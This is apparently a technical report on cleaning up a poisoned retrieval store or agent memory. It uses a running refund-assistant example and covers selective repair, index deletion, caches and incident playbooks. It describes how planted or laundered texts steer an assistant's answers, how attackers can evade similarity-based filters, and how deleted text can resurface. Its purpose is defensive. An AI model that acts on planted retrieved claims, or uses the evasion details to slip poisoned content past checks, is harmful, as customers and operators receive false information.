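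The difficult cases are good transactions that used corrupted data. For example, if a criminal records a false deposit and the bank then pays interest on it, cancelling the deposit leaves the interest payment wrong. The store-credit guide has the same problem, because the agent did its normal job but one of its sources was false. Most documents in a knowledge base are easier to handle, since deleting a false refund page doesn't make an independent warranty page wrong.

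Damage can also spread while investigators are measuring it. In *DDCS*, Liu and Wang describe a database system that immediately blocks every item changed since the malicious transaction began. It identifies these items by their time stamps, so it doesn't need to know which ones are corrupted. It then releases items in phases. The quick phases rule out types of transaction that could not have read the corrupted data, while a slower one checks what each transaction read and wrote.

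The refund team could similarly quarantine everything that changed in the last three weeks, then release content in stages, starting with the imports that neither account could have influenced. This would keep the agent from writing another guide from a planted text during the investigation. But customers would meanwhile get answers that ignored three weeks of updates, and if the team hid edited pages without restoring their earlier versions, some questions would have no source.

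Researchers have recently applied selective undo to AI agents' memories, which store notes from one session for later ones. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, compared several repairs on eight scripted series of tasks. Each repair was given the malicious starting point, so the test did not measure the ability to find it. The table gives the results for attacks with explicit instructions on an agent that retrieves separate memory entries.

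| Repair | Attack still works | Later questions about saved facts answered correctly | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Delete the malicious starting point | No | 0% | 8 |
| Clear the whole memory | No | 0% | 8 |
| Remove everything derived from the starting point | No | 0% | 8 |
| Roll back and replay all later work | No | 75% | 17 |
| Remove derived entries and replay only the affected writing steps | No | 75% | 9 |

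The selective repair needed only one more language model call than doing nothing, while the full rollback needed nine more. When the agent kept one running summary instead of separate entries, the selective method fell back to a full rollback every time and saved no calls. Saving calls is a weaker argument for selective repair in a document store, because re-importing ordinary files mainly takes a parser and an encoder, with no calls to a language model.

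In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to save more of the derived material. Their program uses the agent's records to find everything that depended on a faulty memory. It deletes the faulty memory and keeps derived entries that also have an independent, trusted source. It quarantines an entry without such a source if it still contains a number, date or similar detail found only in the faulty memory. Finally, it repeats the steps needed to produce a correct answer.

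In 150 test cases, the program corrected 85.3% of the failed answers and kept every benign memory. A repair led by a language model corrected 77.3%. However, the original error came back in 26.6% of the cases the program had corrected, compared with 12.1% of those the language model had corrected.

The rule for keeping derived entries may be a weakness, because one clean source is enough to keep an entry, even if that source supports only part of it. If the company's agent had read one genuine store-credit policy along with the false refund document, this rule would keep the guide and its 90-day claim. Deleting everything derived even partly from a planted text would avoid that mistake, but that rule removed 73% of the memories in the LinEra test that Lin and colleagues cite. It would be better to have someone rewrite important pages from clean sources.

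### How often selective repair succeeds

No published test measures how much legitimate content operators lose when they clean a company's RAG store after an attack. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering it. The closest evidence is from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could remove malicious memories and keep the useful ones.

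The researchers wrote 310 cases set in office work, daily life, and coding and science. In each case, the agent starts with a clean memory, then encounters malicious content during an ordinary task. If that content enters its memory, the researchers ask the agent to clean up. The request has the same neutral wording in every case and doesn't identify the malicious entry. A repair succeeds only if the malicious content is gone and every required benign memory is still there.

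The researchers ran the cases on 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models. The table shows the average results for cases in which the malicious content had entered the memory.

| | All required benign memories kept | Some lost |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Malicious content remained | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but in more than a third of those cases they also lost something they should have kept. A test that checked only for removal would have made them look fairly reliable. Lost benign memories caused far more failures than surviving malicious ones.

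Repair rates varied widely around the average. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93% of cases under one agent program, OpenClaw, and 24% under the other, Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per configuration. One of the three language models under test also judged the results. It agreed with two human reviewers on 91% and 92% of a sample of 500 records.

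The 56.1% figure is probably too pessimistic for a team that deletes listed chunks from a document store. The agents had to identify the malicious content themselves, and they could rewrite or drop other memories in the process. The refund team already has the identifiers of twelve chunks, and an ordinary program can delete those without touching the rest. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* also separates the two cases. It covers agents that revise their own stored information and treats a RAG system that reads a fixed document collection as an adjacent topic.

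The result is more relevant when a language model does the editing. An agent asked to "clean up the delivery page" might remove a genuine exception for oversized parcels along with the false fee. The team should compare the page before and after the edit, checking the legitimate sentences as carefully as the false one.

### A score that counts both kinds of loss

The recovery test that Munirathinam reports for memorywire combines removal and preservation in one number. The test is called PurgeBench, and Munirathinam published it separately on the research repository Zenodo in 2026. It puts 30 malicious entries into an agent's memory, runs a recovery procedure and calculates

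RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

RC stands for recovery completeness. ER is eradication, UR is how much of the memory's usefulness remains, and RR is resistance to the malicious entries coming back. All three range from 0 to 1. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either is low.

Suppose a procedure removes 24 of the 30 malicious entries (ER = 0.8), preserves 60% of the memory's usefulness (UR = 0.6) and scores 0.9 for resistance. The harmonic mean of ER and UR is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.69, and RC is 0.69 × 0.9 = 0.62. RC is zero if nothing is removed, because ER is zero, or if the whole memory is wiped, because UR is zero. A procedure that removed all the malicious entries but preserved only 10% of the usefulness could score at most 0.18, although the ordinary average of 1 and 0.1 is 0.55.

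Purging every entry from an untrusted source scored highest of the seven procedures in the test, at 0.64. OWASP Agent Memory Guard, a set of content detectors, scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. The detectors look for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets, but the malicious entries were plausible false statements. The refund chunks would probably get past them for the same reason.

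The purge eradicated four of the five types of malicious entry in the test (direct, laundered, dormant and procedural) but removed none of the fifth, malicious instructions embedded in trusted memories. Its score of 0.64 is not the share of malicious entries it removed. If the five types were equally common, ER would be 0.8, and a purge that was otherwise perfect would score 0.89. The lower score suggests that the purge also lost useful memories or allowed some malicious entries to return.

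The procedures that preserved the genuine memories removed none of the entries of the fifth type, which resemble the altered delivery page. Munirathinam's tool therefore sets suspicious entries aside for a person to review. Munirathinam suggests future research on cutting out only the malicious part of an entry.

The purge worked on laundered entries in the test, but it may not work in the refund case. A purge by source can remove an entry only if the entry's label shows an untrusted origin. The labels in the test must have kept that information, but the store-credit guide's label did not.

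This is weak evidence for exact scores, because 30 entries is a small sample and Munirathinam wrote the test, the memory format and the recovery tool. Munirathinam acknowledges the conflict and has published the test so that others can repeat it. The large gap between source records and content detectors is more informative than the exact scores, but it also needs an independent test.

### What a small error rate costs

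Before removing anything, the team has to decide how widely to look for planted texts. MS-MARCO, the largest of the question sets used in PoisonedRAG, has 8,841,823 legitimate texts. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate examined all of them, it would wrongly flag about 88,000.

A traceback examines far fewer texts. RAGOrigin's scope for the refund question contained 30 chunks, 23 of them legitimate. Even at a 3% false positive rate, the highest in its main tests, RAGOrigin would wrongly flag an average of 0.69 legitimate chunks.

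| | Whole store | Traceback scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate texts examined | 8,841,823 | 23 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Legitimate texts flagged | 88,418 | 0.69 on average |
| Planted texts flagged, if the method finds them all | 500 | 7 |
| Review time at five minutes per text | 7,410 hours | 38 minutes |

The 500 planted texts in the table are those Zou and colleagues used. Only about one in 178 flagged texts would be planted, and reviewing the flagged texts would take one person more than three and a half years.

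Human review wouldn't fix the false positives from scanning the whole store, even if the company could afford it. Reviewers who judged 95% of texts correctly would confirm 475 of the 500 planted texts, but they would also mark about 4,400 legitimate ones as planted, so roughly nine out of ten deletions would be mistakes. To keep wrongly flagged texts below 100 before review, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.001%.

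Narrow traceback makes fewer errors, but they can add up. A hundred investigations like the refund case would flag about 69 legitimate chunks. The most useful page on a subject is probably at greatest risk, like the genuine 14-day policy that RAGOrigin only narrowly cleared in the earlier example. With only about eight flagged chunks to read, the team has no good reason to skip the review.

### Rare and dissenting documents

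A wrong deletion does less harm if another document contains the same information. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to clean a whole knowledge base without starting from a bad answer. The method links each document to its most similar neighbours and keeps only unusually strong links. Because attackers often plant several similar texts for one question, it then flags any group of three or more documents that are all linked to each other. On HotpotQA, removing the flagged documents cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 97% to 6%.

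Jin and colleagues also report that wrongly removing documents had a negligible effect on the system's usefulness, because other documents repeated their content. Even if that is true on average, the losses may still matter to a company. Suppose each question depends on a single document and the operator wrongly deletes 1% of documents at random. Accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point, but the assistant would lose its only source for about 1% of questions. At 100,000 questions a day, this could affect about 1,000 customers daily.

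CleanBase is unlikely to flag a document that resembles nothing else. It is more likely to wrongly flag legitimate pages that closely resemble each other, such as product descriptions written from one template. Because it relies on similarity, it also lets a single planted document through. Jin and colleagues found that attackers could largely evade the method by planting fewer or less similar texts, although this lowered their success rate. AuthChain, the single-document attack described earlier, suggests that the drop need not be large.

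Filters that favour agreement have the opposite weakness, because they can remove genuine text when planted text outnumbers it. *ShieldRAG* (2026) prompts a language model to remove "irrelevant, conflicting, or unsupported documents" from the search results and to prefer consistent information. In the refund prompt, three planted chunks give 90 days and one genuine chunk gives 14, so the genuine chunk conflicts with the majority. *ShieldRAG* filters the results for one question at a time, but an operator who used the same rule to delete documents would make the error permanent.

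Disagreement with the rest of the knowledge base is a good reason to check a document's source, but it isn't enough to justify deleting the document. Documents that disagree can be the most valuable ones in the store. A safety notice may correct years of older manuals, a refund page for one country may state a real exception to the general rule, and a new policy conflicts with every page that still describes the old one.

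A reviewer can check for this before a deletion becomes final by quarantining the flagged chunk, asking several questions that used to retrieve it, and looking at the new search results. If no other legitimate chunk covers the subject, the reviewer should ask the document's owner to confirm the deletion or supply a replacement. In the refund case, the reviewer would ask the policy's owner one extra question if RAGOrigin flags the 14-day page.

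## Does deleting a text remove it from the index and from every copy?

The refund team has decided what to do with each of the twelve planted chunks and now sends the delete commands, which the database confirms almost at once. In most systems, searches then stop returning the chunks, but the embeddings stay in the index files, and copies of the text may remain in caches, summaries and backups.

If deleted text remains in the files, someone who obtains them may recover it, which matters if the text is private. Planted text may also still reach a customer through an answer, which the refund team is trying to stop. Much of the research on deletion is about privacy, so its findings can seem more alarming for a poisoned knowledge base than they are.

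### How a graph index searches

HNSW, the search method introduced earlier, stores embeddings in a graph with several layers. The bottom layer contains every chunk, and each higher layer contains a random sample of the one below. If each layer keeps one chunk in sixteen, the bottom layer would hold the company's 100,000 chunks and the next three would hold about 6,250, 390 and 24. Links in the upper layers tend to cover long distances, while links at the bottom join close neighbours.

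A search for the refund question goes as follows:

1. It starts at a chunk in the top layer and compares the question with that chunk's neighbours.
2. It moves to the closest neighbour, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer to the question than the current chunk.
3. It drops to the same chunk in the layer below and continues from there.
4. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates, perhaps 64, and explores their neighbours until the list stops improving. It then returns the top five.

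*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) reports tests on four datasets of a million points each. A search needed about 1,100 to 1,800 comparisons and found 72% to 92% of the ten closest points.

### Why most systems only mark an entry as deleted

HNSW has a procedure for adding a chunk but none for removing one. Its search follows links from one chunk to another. If the main route to the genuine 14-day policy runs through a planted refund chunk, erasing that chunk could stop the search from finding the policy.

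One way to repair the graph after deleting a chunk is to link all the chunk's neighbours to each other. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* proves that this preserves the path of a simple search that passes through the deleted chunk. But a chunk with 32 neighbours could need 496 links, and every extra link adds comparisons to later searches.

Most systems use soft deletion. They mark the entry, often with what is called a tombstone, and searches may pass through the entry but must not return it. Operators rebuild the index from time to time, and according to *Curator* (2024), an HNSW index may also reuse a marked entry's slot for a new chunk, which overwrites the old embedding. Until one of these happens, the embedding stays in the index.

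### What can someone recover from the files?

In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues tested whether deleting a text removes it from the index in three HNSW implementations. They put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into each and chose 10% to delete. They then inspected the stored data directly instead of querying the database.

| System | What happened | What it establishes |
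|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB | The normal delete command hid 500 records, but the researchers read all 500 embeddings from the index | Deleted embeddings remain |
| FAISS, HNSW index | The delete command returned an error, and the researchers extracted all 5,000 embeddings | This type of index can't delete |
| Weaviate | The database grew from 52.5 MB to 55.4 MB after the deletions | Deleted embeddings probably remain, but nobody extracted them |

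Only the ChromaDB test directly shows that embeddings survive a successful deletion.

The researchers then used Vec2Text, a model that reconstructs text from its embedding. It guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the target, and corrects the guess. From 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers trained it on medical text. Rebuilding the index doesn't help if someone has already copied the old file.

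This is a serious problem for a hospital that has promised to erase a patient's record. It matters much less for a false refund rule, because the attacker already knows what it said. ChromaDB returned nothing when the researchers asked for a deleted record, so the finding gives no reason to think a normal search would show customers the planted text.

There are two exceptions. The altered delivery page might contain personal data as well as the false fee. Restoring an old copy of the deletion marks could also make a planted chunk searchable again if the system stores those marks separately from the index, as *Ghost Vectors* describes for ChromaDB.

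Chakraborttii and colleagues also propose encrypting deleted embeddings and destroying the key. This reduced recovery of personal details to zero, but the encrypted entries stayed in the graph, and recall in the top ten results fell from 100% to 90.4%. For a planted text with no private content, this protection would not justify the loss of recall.

### Does a deleted text still influence the search?

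An entry marked as deleted can still affect the route a search takes. In a smaller test with 1,000 texts, Chakraborttii and colleagues found that searches made 672.7 comparisons on average both before and after soft deletion, and 669.9 after true deletion. They also report that 95% of the results differed between soft and true deletion. This figure refers to sets of neighbours in the paper's text but to individual neighbours in its table. If it refers to sets, a single changed neighbour would make the whole set count as different. The test also used only questions placed very close to the deleted texts, where changes are most likely.

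Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, studied this influence through the ordinary search interface. They first checked that deletion worked, and in 270 trials on five systems, no deleted record appeared in the top 40 results. They then deleted the first-ranked record from a ChromaDB store of 500 artificial personal records and measured how far the average embedding of the top five results moved.

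Mukkuzhi and colleagues measured a median shift of 0.1522 after deleting a record from the top five, compared with 0.0412 after deleting a similar record from outside it. Deleting the top-five record produced the larger shift in 53 of 54 paired tests. They conclude that the deleted record leaves a lasting imprint on the graph.

There is a simpler explanation for most of the effect. Deleting the first result brings a new record into fifth place. If x is the deleted embedding, y is its replacement and the other four results stay the same, the average moves by

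shift = ‖x − y‖ / 5

A shift of 0.1522 corresponds to a distance of 0.761 between the two embeddings, or a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Two records on the same subject could easily be that similar. An exact search, which uses no graph, would show the same shift.

The rebuild test supports this explanation. When the researchers built a new index whose graph had never contained the deleted records, the shift was still 0.1522. However, an experimental repair of the graph's links reduced the reported shift to 0.0012, which doesn't fit the explanation. Replacement alone would produce so small a shift only if the new record were almost identical to the deleted one.

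The smaller shift of 0.0412 may be better evidence that the deletion disturbed the graph. The deleted record wasn't among the top five, so an exact search would have shown no change.

The refund team deletes the planted chunk to change the results. When that chunk disappears from rank 1, a legitimate one should enter the prompt. *Ghost Echoes* gives the team a reason to check which chunk replaced it, but the planted text itself never came back.

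### When a mark does not stop retrieval

A more relevant danger is that a system records a text as invalid but returns it anyway. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems for AI agents. They loaded each with a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an agent to make a decision. For example, the old policy might allow a software release with one reviewer's approval, while the new one forbids it.

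Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its expiry filter switched off returned the revoked policy in all 81 combinations of nine scenarios and nine models, and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The table shows how well different defences worked.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
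| Checking the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filtering out revoked records during retrieval | 0% |

Telling the model to ignore outdated facts helped little because the prompt didn't show which policy was outdated. The retrieval filter worked because the model never received the revoked policy. With mem0's default filter on, the system withheld the revoked record.

An application can filter out revoked information only if it receives a mark showing that the information was revoked. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, three systems never recorded the revocation. A fourth, Zep, recorded it in six of nine scenarios but didn't pass the mark to the application.

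The study covered agent memories rather than poisoned document stores, and its revoked records were an organization's own old policies. Still, a quarantine works the same way. If the refund team labels a chunk "quarantined" and the retriever ignores the label, customers will keep hearing about the 90-day rule.

### Where else the text survives

A RAG system usually holds the same text, or answers based on it, in several places. The table lists the main ones.

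| Place | How the text can reach a customer again |
|---|---|
| Another copy of the index | A server that has not yet processed the deletion answers the question |
| Keyword index | The assistant combines embedding search with keyword search, and the keyword search finds it |
| Answer cache | The system repeats a saved "90 days" answer without searching |
| Open conversation | The model reads its own earlier answer |
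| Summary or saved answer | A new document repeats the claim under a new identifier |
| Agent memory | The agent recalls a note it made before the cleanup |
| Backup | Someone restores the store after a fault |
| Original source | The next synchronisation imports the text again |

Lin and colleagues give a similar list for agents, which also includes shared stores and the lessons agents draw from past tasks. They cite a study in which an agent repeatedly built new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

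The original source needs particular attention because a deleted text can return from it after a delay. Many import programs fetch only files that have changed. If the team deletes a chunk from the index but leaves the false refund document in its shared folder, the nightly import may skip the document for weeks. A full synchronisation, or a small edit to the document, would then put the text back in the index. The reverse happened in Eric's experiment, where he fixed the source but the derived collection kept the false refund period.

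Backups also delay full removal. If the refund team restored a backup made during the attack, it would have to repeat its deletions, so it needs to keep its deletion list for at least as long as it keeps any such backup. Lin and colleagues write that a rollback must also cover the indexes and caches that serve answers.

### Can the remaining texts imply a deleted one?

Information can also survive the deletion of every copy if other texts imply it. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long fictional conversations, where other messages implied each secret without stating it. For example, a contract, a company filing and a dinner invitation could together reveal that a firm belonged to an executive's wife.

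The researchers deleted the message that stated the secret, then tested five memory designs with four language models. They measured recovery both by asking the assistant in the normal way and by giving the same model all the surviving evidence directly. The table shows the results for a design that stores every message unchanged.

| Messages deleted | Recovered through normal search | Recovered from all surviving evidence |
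|---|---|---|
| The one stating the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| That one and the ten most similar | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| That one and ten chosen by a language model | 8–11% | 41–46% |

Across the five designs, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable after the model-guided deletions. Deleting more messages from the same list of 20 candidates helped little, because that list contained only about half the evidence. In a smaller test, expanding the list to 60 candidates while still deleting ten messages reduced recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points.

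*MEMCUT* tests privacy in agent memory. Its results probably overstate the danger for a typical planted text, because genuine messages can imply a true secret, but a company's genuine documents shouldn't imply a false 90-day refund period. The risk is greater if an attacker split the claim across several texts, as in the two chunks that together gave every customer premium status, or if employees wrote new pages based on it.

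The gap between the two columns also matters for testing, since an assistant may have stopped giving the bad answer only because it isn't retrieving the evidence for it. To check, the team can put any surviving texts related to the claim directly into a prompt and see whether the assistant answers "90 days" again.

### Did Copilot answer from deleted documents?

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration in a commercial product. The researchers put a fake sales report in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, then deleted it and repeated the same question until the answer changed. Microsoft 365 Copilot continued to use the report for a short time after the deletion, and its citation led to a page that no longer existed.

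| Change in SharePoint | Malicious information | Genuine information |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the document | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Removing the information but keeping the document | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

The researchers attribute the delay to a cached index that Copilot updated periodically, although they could only observe the product from outside. A 42-second window is harmless for most companies, but it could matter to an investigator because the attacker can delete the document right after a victim has read the answer.

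RoyChowdhury and colleagues also describe a longer-lasting form of laundering, in which an employee asks Copilot about sales, saves its false answer as a new document and shares it. Copilot can keep using the new document even if the attacker then deletes the original.

It's unclear whether the delays measured in 2024 still apply. Microsoft still describes an organization-wide index built from SharePoint files, so a gap between changing a file and updating the index remains possible. Other delays can be much longer. For a preview feature that displays data from outside systems, Microsoft allows up to 30 days to process a deletion. With connectors built by other companies, Microsoft learns of a deletion only when the connector reports it. In the support forum thread *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed*, Keshav put the delay for permission changes at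 24 to 48 hours. None of these figures measures how long an ordinary SharePoint deletion takes to reach the index.

Microsoft lets companies keep chosen SharePoint sites out of Copilot's general search results. Until 2026, files from those sites could still appear if the user had recently opened them, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026). Microsoft has now removed that exception. It applied to hidden files, not deleted ones, but it shows how text can reach the prompt by a second route that a check of the main index would miss.

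### How deletions degrade search quality

Twelve tombstones among 100,000 chunks should make no noticeable difference to search, but problems arise as they accumulate. Suppose the company edits 1,000 chunks a day, and each edit marks an old entry and adds a new one. Unless the system reuses the marked slots, the index will hold 30,000 marked entries after a month, or 23% of the total.

*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* compares several ways of deleting points, including its own method, SPatch, which adds the most useful links between a deleted point's neighbours. Its million-point tests removed 80% of the points.

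| Method | Effect on recall | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tombstones | Highest recall | About three times as many comparisons as SPatch, and no memory freed |
| Erasing points without repair | Fastest fall | Missed results |
| Linking each neighbour to its nearest fellow neighbour | Slightly better than no repair | Missed results |
| Rebuilding periodically | 2 to 5 percentage points above SPatch | Long rebuilds |
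| SPatch | About 5 to 10 points below tombstones | Some loss of recall |

Tombstones may do worse when a store also keeps growing and changing. *MERIT* (2026) reports that leftover links to deleted entries take up places in the search's candidate list, and that the resulting loss builds up over many updates. The million-point tests only deleted points, which may be why they didn't show this loss.

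Repeated updates can also leave a chunk in the index but unreachable by search. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) proposes a backup index to cover such points. This could happen to a planted text as easily as to a genuine one, and searches during an investigation would then miss it. Rebuilding the index would make it reachable again, so a planted chunk that the team missed might start appearing in answers only after the cleanup.

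### When is a full rebuild worth its cost?

A rebuild can mean several things. Compaction removes marked entries and tidies the index. Building a new graph can reuse the stored embeddings. A full re-import parses, chunks and embeds the original files again.

Soft deletion is enough to protect answers if there are few planted chunks and the retriever reliably excludes entries marked as deleted before choosing the top five. Compacting the index or building a new graph makes sense when tombstones slow the search, the index type can't delete, or the law requires the data to be gone. With personal data, the company also has to deal with old index files and backups.

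A full re-import is worth the effort when the team can't trust the ingestion pipeline between the source and the index. For example, the attacker may have changed the chunking rules, or the ingestion log may be incomplete. Reusing the old embeddings could then carry the same faults into the new index. But even a full re-import brings back any planted document that is still in the source.

Whether a full re-import is worthwhile often depends on the size of the store. If the encoder processes 200 chunks a second, embedding the refund company's 100,000 chunks takes a little over eight minutes, while the 8.8 million texts in MS-MARCO would take about 12 hours. The refund company might as well do a full re-import, since discussing whether it's necessary would take longer.

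### Rebuilding the index step by step

The order of these steps matters, because a planted text can return between any two of them.

1. Block re-entry. The team adds the hashes of the planted chunks and their parent files to a blocklist in the import program. Since a small edit changes a hash, it also holds new imports from the two accounts for review. It checks the import queue too, because a job that started earlier may already have fetched the false documents.

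2. Fix the source. The team removes the false refund documents from their folder, restores the delivery page and corrects the store-credit guide. If the text came from an outside website, the company can't edit it, so it should disconnect the site or import only an approved copy.

3. Choose between compaction and a rebuild. If the team rebuilds, it should record which files, parser, chunking rules and encoder it uses, so that it can explain any differences later.

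4. Build the new index beside the old one. The assistant keeps using the old index, with the planted chunks filtered out. At 1,000 changes a day, about 42 legitimate changes would arrive during a one-hour build. The system must write them to both indexes or add them to the new one before the switch.

5. Compare the two. Without those new changes, the new index should hold 99,990 chunks: the original 100,000, minus the twelve planted ones, plus the corrected versions of the delivery and store-credit chunks. The team searches it for the planted hashes and the false support number. It also runs past questions from the log through an exact search of both indexes. Any difference must then come from the content, not from the graph. Comparing exact and HNSW searches on the new index shows how much the graph misses.

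6. Switch. The assistant should reach the index through a name that the team can point at the new version, so that every server changes together. The keyword index has to change at the same time. The old index then goes offline as evidence. If it stays available as an automatic fallback, a brief fault could put the planted chunks back into use.

7. Clear the caches. Doing this only before the switch would let the old index fill them again. Some caches reuse an answer for any question with a similar embedding, so deleting the entry for the customer's exact wording isn't enough. The team can use the answer log to find every response whose prompt contained a planted chunk, or simply empty the whole cache and accept slower answers for a few hours. It should also end open conversations that contain the false answer, and remove agents' notes based on it.

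## In what order should a team respond, and how does it know the cleanup worked?

Customers keep asking questions while the team investigates, and every search, import and deletion changes the evidence. The team has to decide what to do in the first hour, before it knows how many texts the attacker planted. It also needs to agree in advance on what counts as a successful cleanup.

### The published playbooks

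The Coalition for Secure AI's Poison-RAG playbook comes closest to an official procedure for a poisoned store. It covers a narrower attack, in which someone changes the tags on items in a recommendation system to promote or hide them in search results. The table lists its steps and what the refund team would have to add.

| Step | What happens | What the refund case also needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor | Software checks new tags for suspicious changes | A way to start from a customer's complaint |
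| 2. Decide | If the software finds no injection, the workflow ends | A review of complaints that the software can't explain |
| 3. Quarantine | The system temporarily removes the item from the index | A copy of the evidence |
| 4. Alert | The metadata team receives the flagged tags | Notice to the policy's owner and account administrators |
| 5. Review | A person removes, revises or approves the tags | A search for related texts and their source |
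| 6. Rebuild | The system makes new embeddings for approved items | Tests of the new index |
| 7. Log | The team records the incident for long-term monitoring | A search for customers who received false answers |

The same framework has a second playbook for poisoned agent memories and knowledge bases. In it, the security team also receives the logs and retrieval traces, and later resets the agent's state. Neither playbook has a step for testing the result. The framework's general workflow fills some of the gaps by recommending making forensic copies, identifying affected users, and trying to reproduce the attack after the repair.

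Other guidance covers the store itself in less detail. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, defines RAG poisoning, but its containment, eradication and recovery steps concentrate on models, prompts and training data, and none deals with a retrieval store. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* gives more specific steps, which are to suspend the affected knowledge base and data source, return the documents to a known good state, and audit recent imports.

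Suspending the whole knowledge base may be too drastic. Saul (2025), who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that isolating a vector store can take down production, and that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker. Saul recommends working out beforehand how much each option would harm the business and who may approve it.

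### Stopping the harm and keeping the evidence

Published advice differs on what to do first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends containing compromised agents first, by revoking credentials, stopping synchronisation and making shared storage read-only, and then preserving the logs and recording hashes of the retrieval indexes.

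There is little conflict between containing the incident and preserving evidence if containment doesn't erase anything. Quarantine changes one field in a chunk's record and leaves the text and embedding in place. If the team notes the time and the field's old value, it can hide a chunk first and copy the index a few minutes later without losing evidence.

For the refund complaint, a sensible first hour would be:

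1. Pause imports, index compaction and automatic log deletion. An hour's pause delays about 42 legitimate updates.
2. Answer refund questions with a fixed text approved by the policy's owner, because other planted chunks may move up when the known ones disappear.
3. Quarantine the three known chunks.
4. Copy the document texts, both indexes, the deletion marks, the caches and the logs. The team hashes this frozen copy and stores it where the assistant can't search it.
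5. Restart imports, but hold new texts from the account that supplied the chunks.

The text and embeddings of the company's 100,000 chunks take up about 610 MB, so copying them should take less than a minute. The pause in step 1 keeps the parts of the copy consistent with each other.

The team should check that the quarantine has taken effect. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of hiding items in the vector database Milvus. When the database applied the filter during the search, 29% to 48% of searches made immediately after the change still returned the hidden item. On a standalone server, this delay was usually under half a second, which matters little to customers but could spoil a test that starts too soon. When the application instead checked each result against a separate list, no searches returned the hidden item. This second method can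 leave the prompt short of chunks, but retrieving four times as many candidates prevented that.

As the investigation finds more texts, the team extends the quarantine to them and preferably to everything derived from them. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) follows this order for agent memories, withdrawing all affected items first, then building replacements and republishing only those that pass validation. The store-credit guide would therefore stay hidden until its owner approved a corrected version.

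### Finding the false answers already given

Removing a text doesn't help the customers who have already read it. To find them, the team searches the answer log for the hash of each confirmed planted chunk, counting only prompts that contained the chunk. Searching by hash excludes answers based on the delivery page before the attacker altered it, which a search by document name would include.

In the refund example, the assistant answered 2.1 million questions during the three weeks of the attack. The next table gives invented results and counts each answer once.

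| Subject of the planted text | Prompts that contained it | Answers that repeated a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds (seven chunks) | 1,400 | 900 |
| Delivery | 540 | 310 |
| Locked accounts | 260 | 180 |
| Repairs | 180 | 110 |
| Cancellations | 120 | 70 |
| Store credit | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 2,600 | 1,630 |

The second column shows exposure and the third shows which answers need correcting, and the difference can be large. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a set of facts, some of them wrong, and had the agents save conclusions based on them. After they corrected a wrong fact, only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from it were false. The tests used artificial logic rules, so the proportion could be very different for customer answers. They still show why the team should read the answers before contacting 2,600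 people.

A language model can help sort the answers. However, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *When the Playbook Breaks* that a commercial model's safety rules may stop it from analysing malicious text. They suggest having an open model ready in an isolated environment.

The team should run a second search on the assistant's answers, looking for "90 days" in refund conversations and the false support number in all conversations. This can find answers that came from a cache, or later turns of a conversation in which the assistant relied on its own earlier mistake. If the false number appears in an answer whose prompt contained no known planted text, and neither a cache nor an earlier mistake explains it, there may be a thirteenth planted chunk.

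### What is lost if only the answers were kept

Without the retrieved chunks, the team would have only the second search. Suppose 0.3% of all answers contain "90 days", mostly in answers about warranties and payment terms. The search would return 6,300 answers, which would take 105 hours to read at one minute each. If 840 of the 900 false refund answers use that phrase, only 13% of the results would be relevant.

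The search would also miss the other 60 answers, which might contain "three months" or "yes, you can still return it". Refusals caused by a planted text would be even harder to find. Whenever the team discovered another planted text, it would have to guess how the assistant had worded the text's claim, instead of searching for one more hash.

The answers alone don't show which customers to contact either, unless the log also links them to an account or session.

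### Whom to tell and what to reverse

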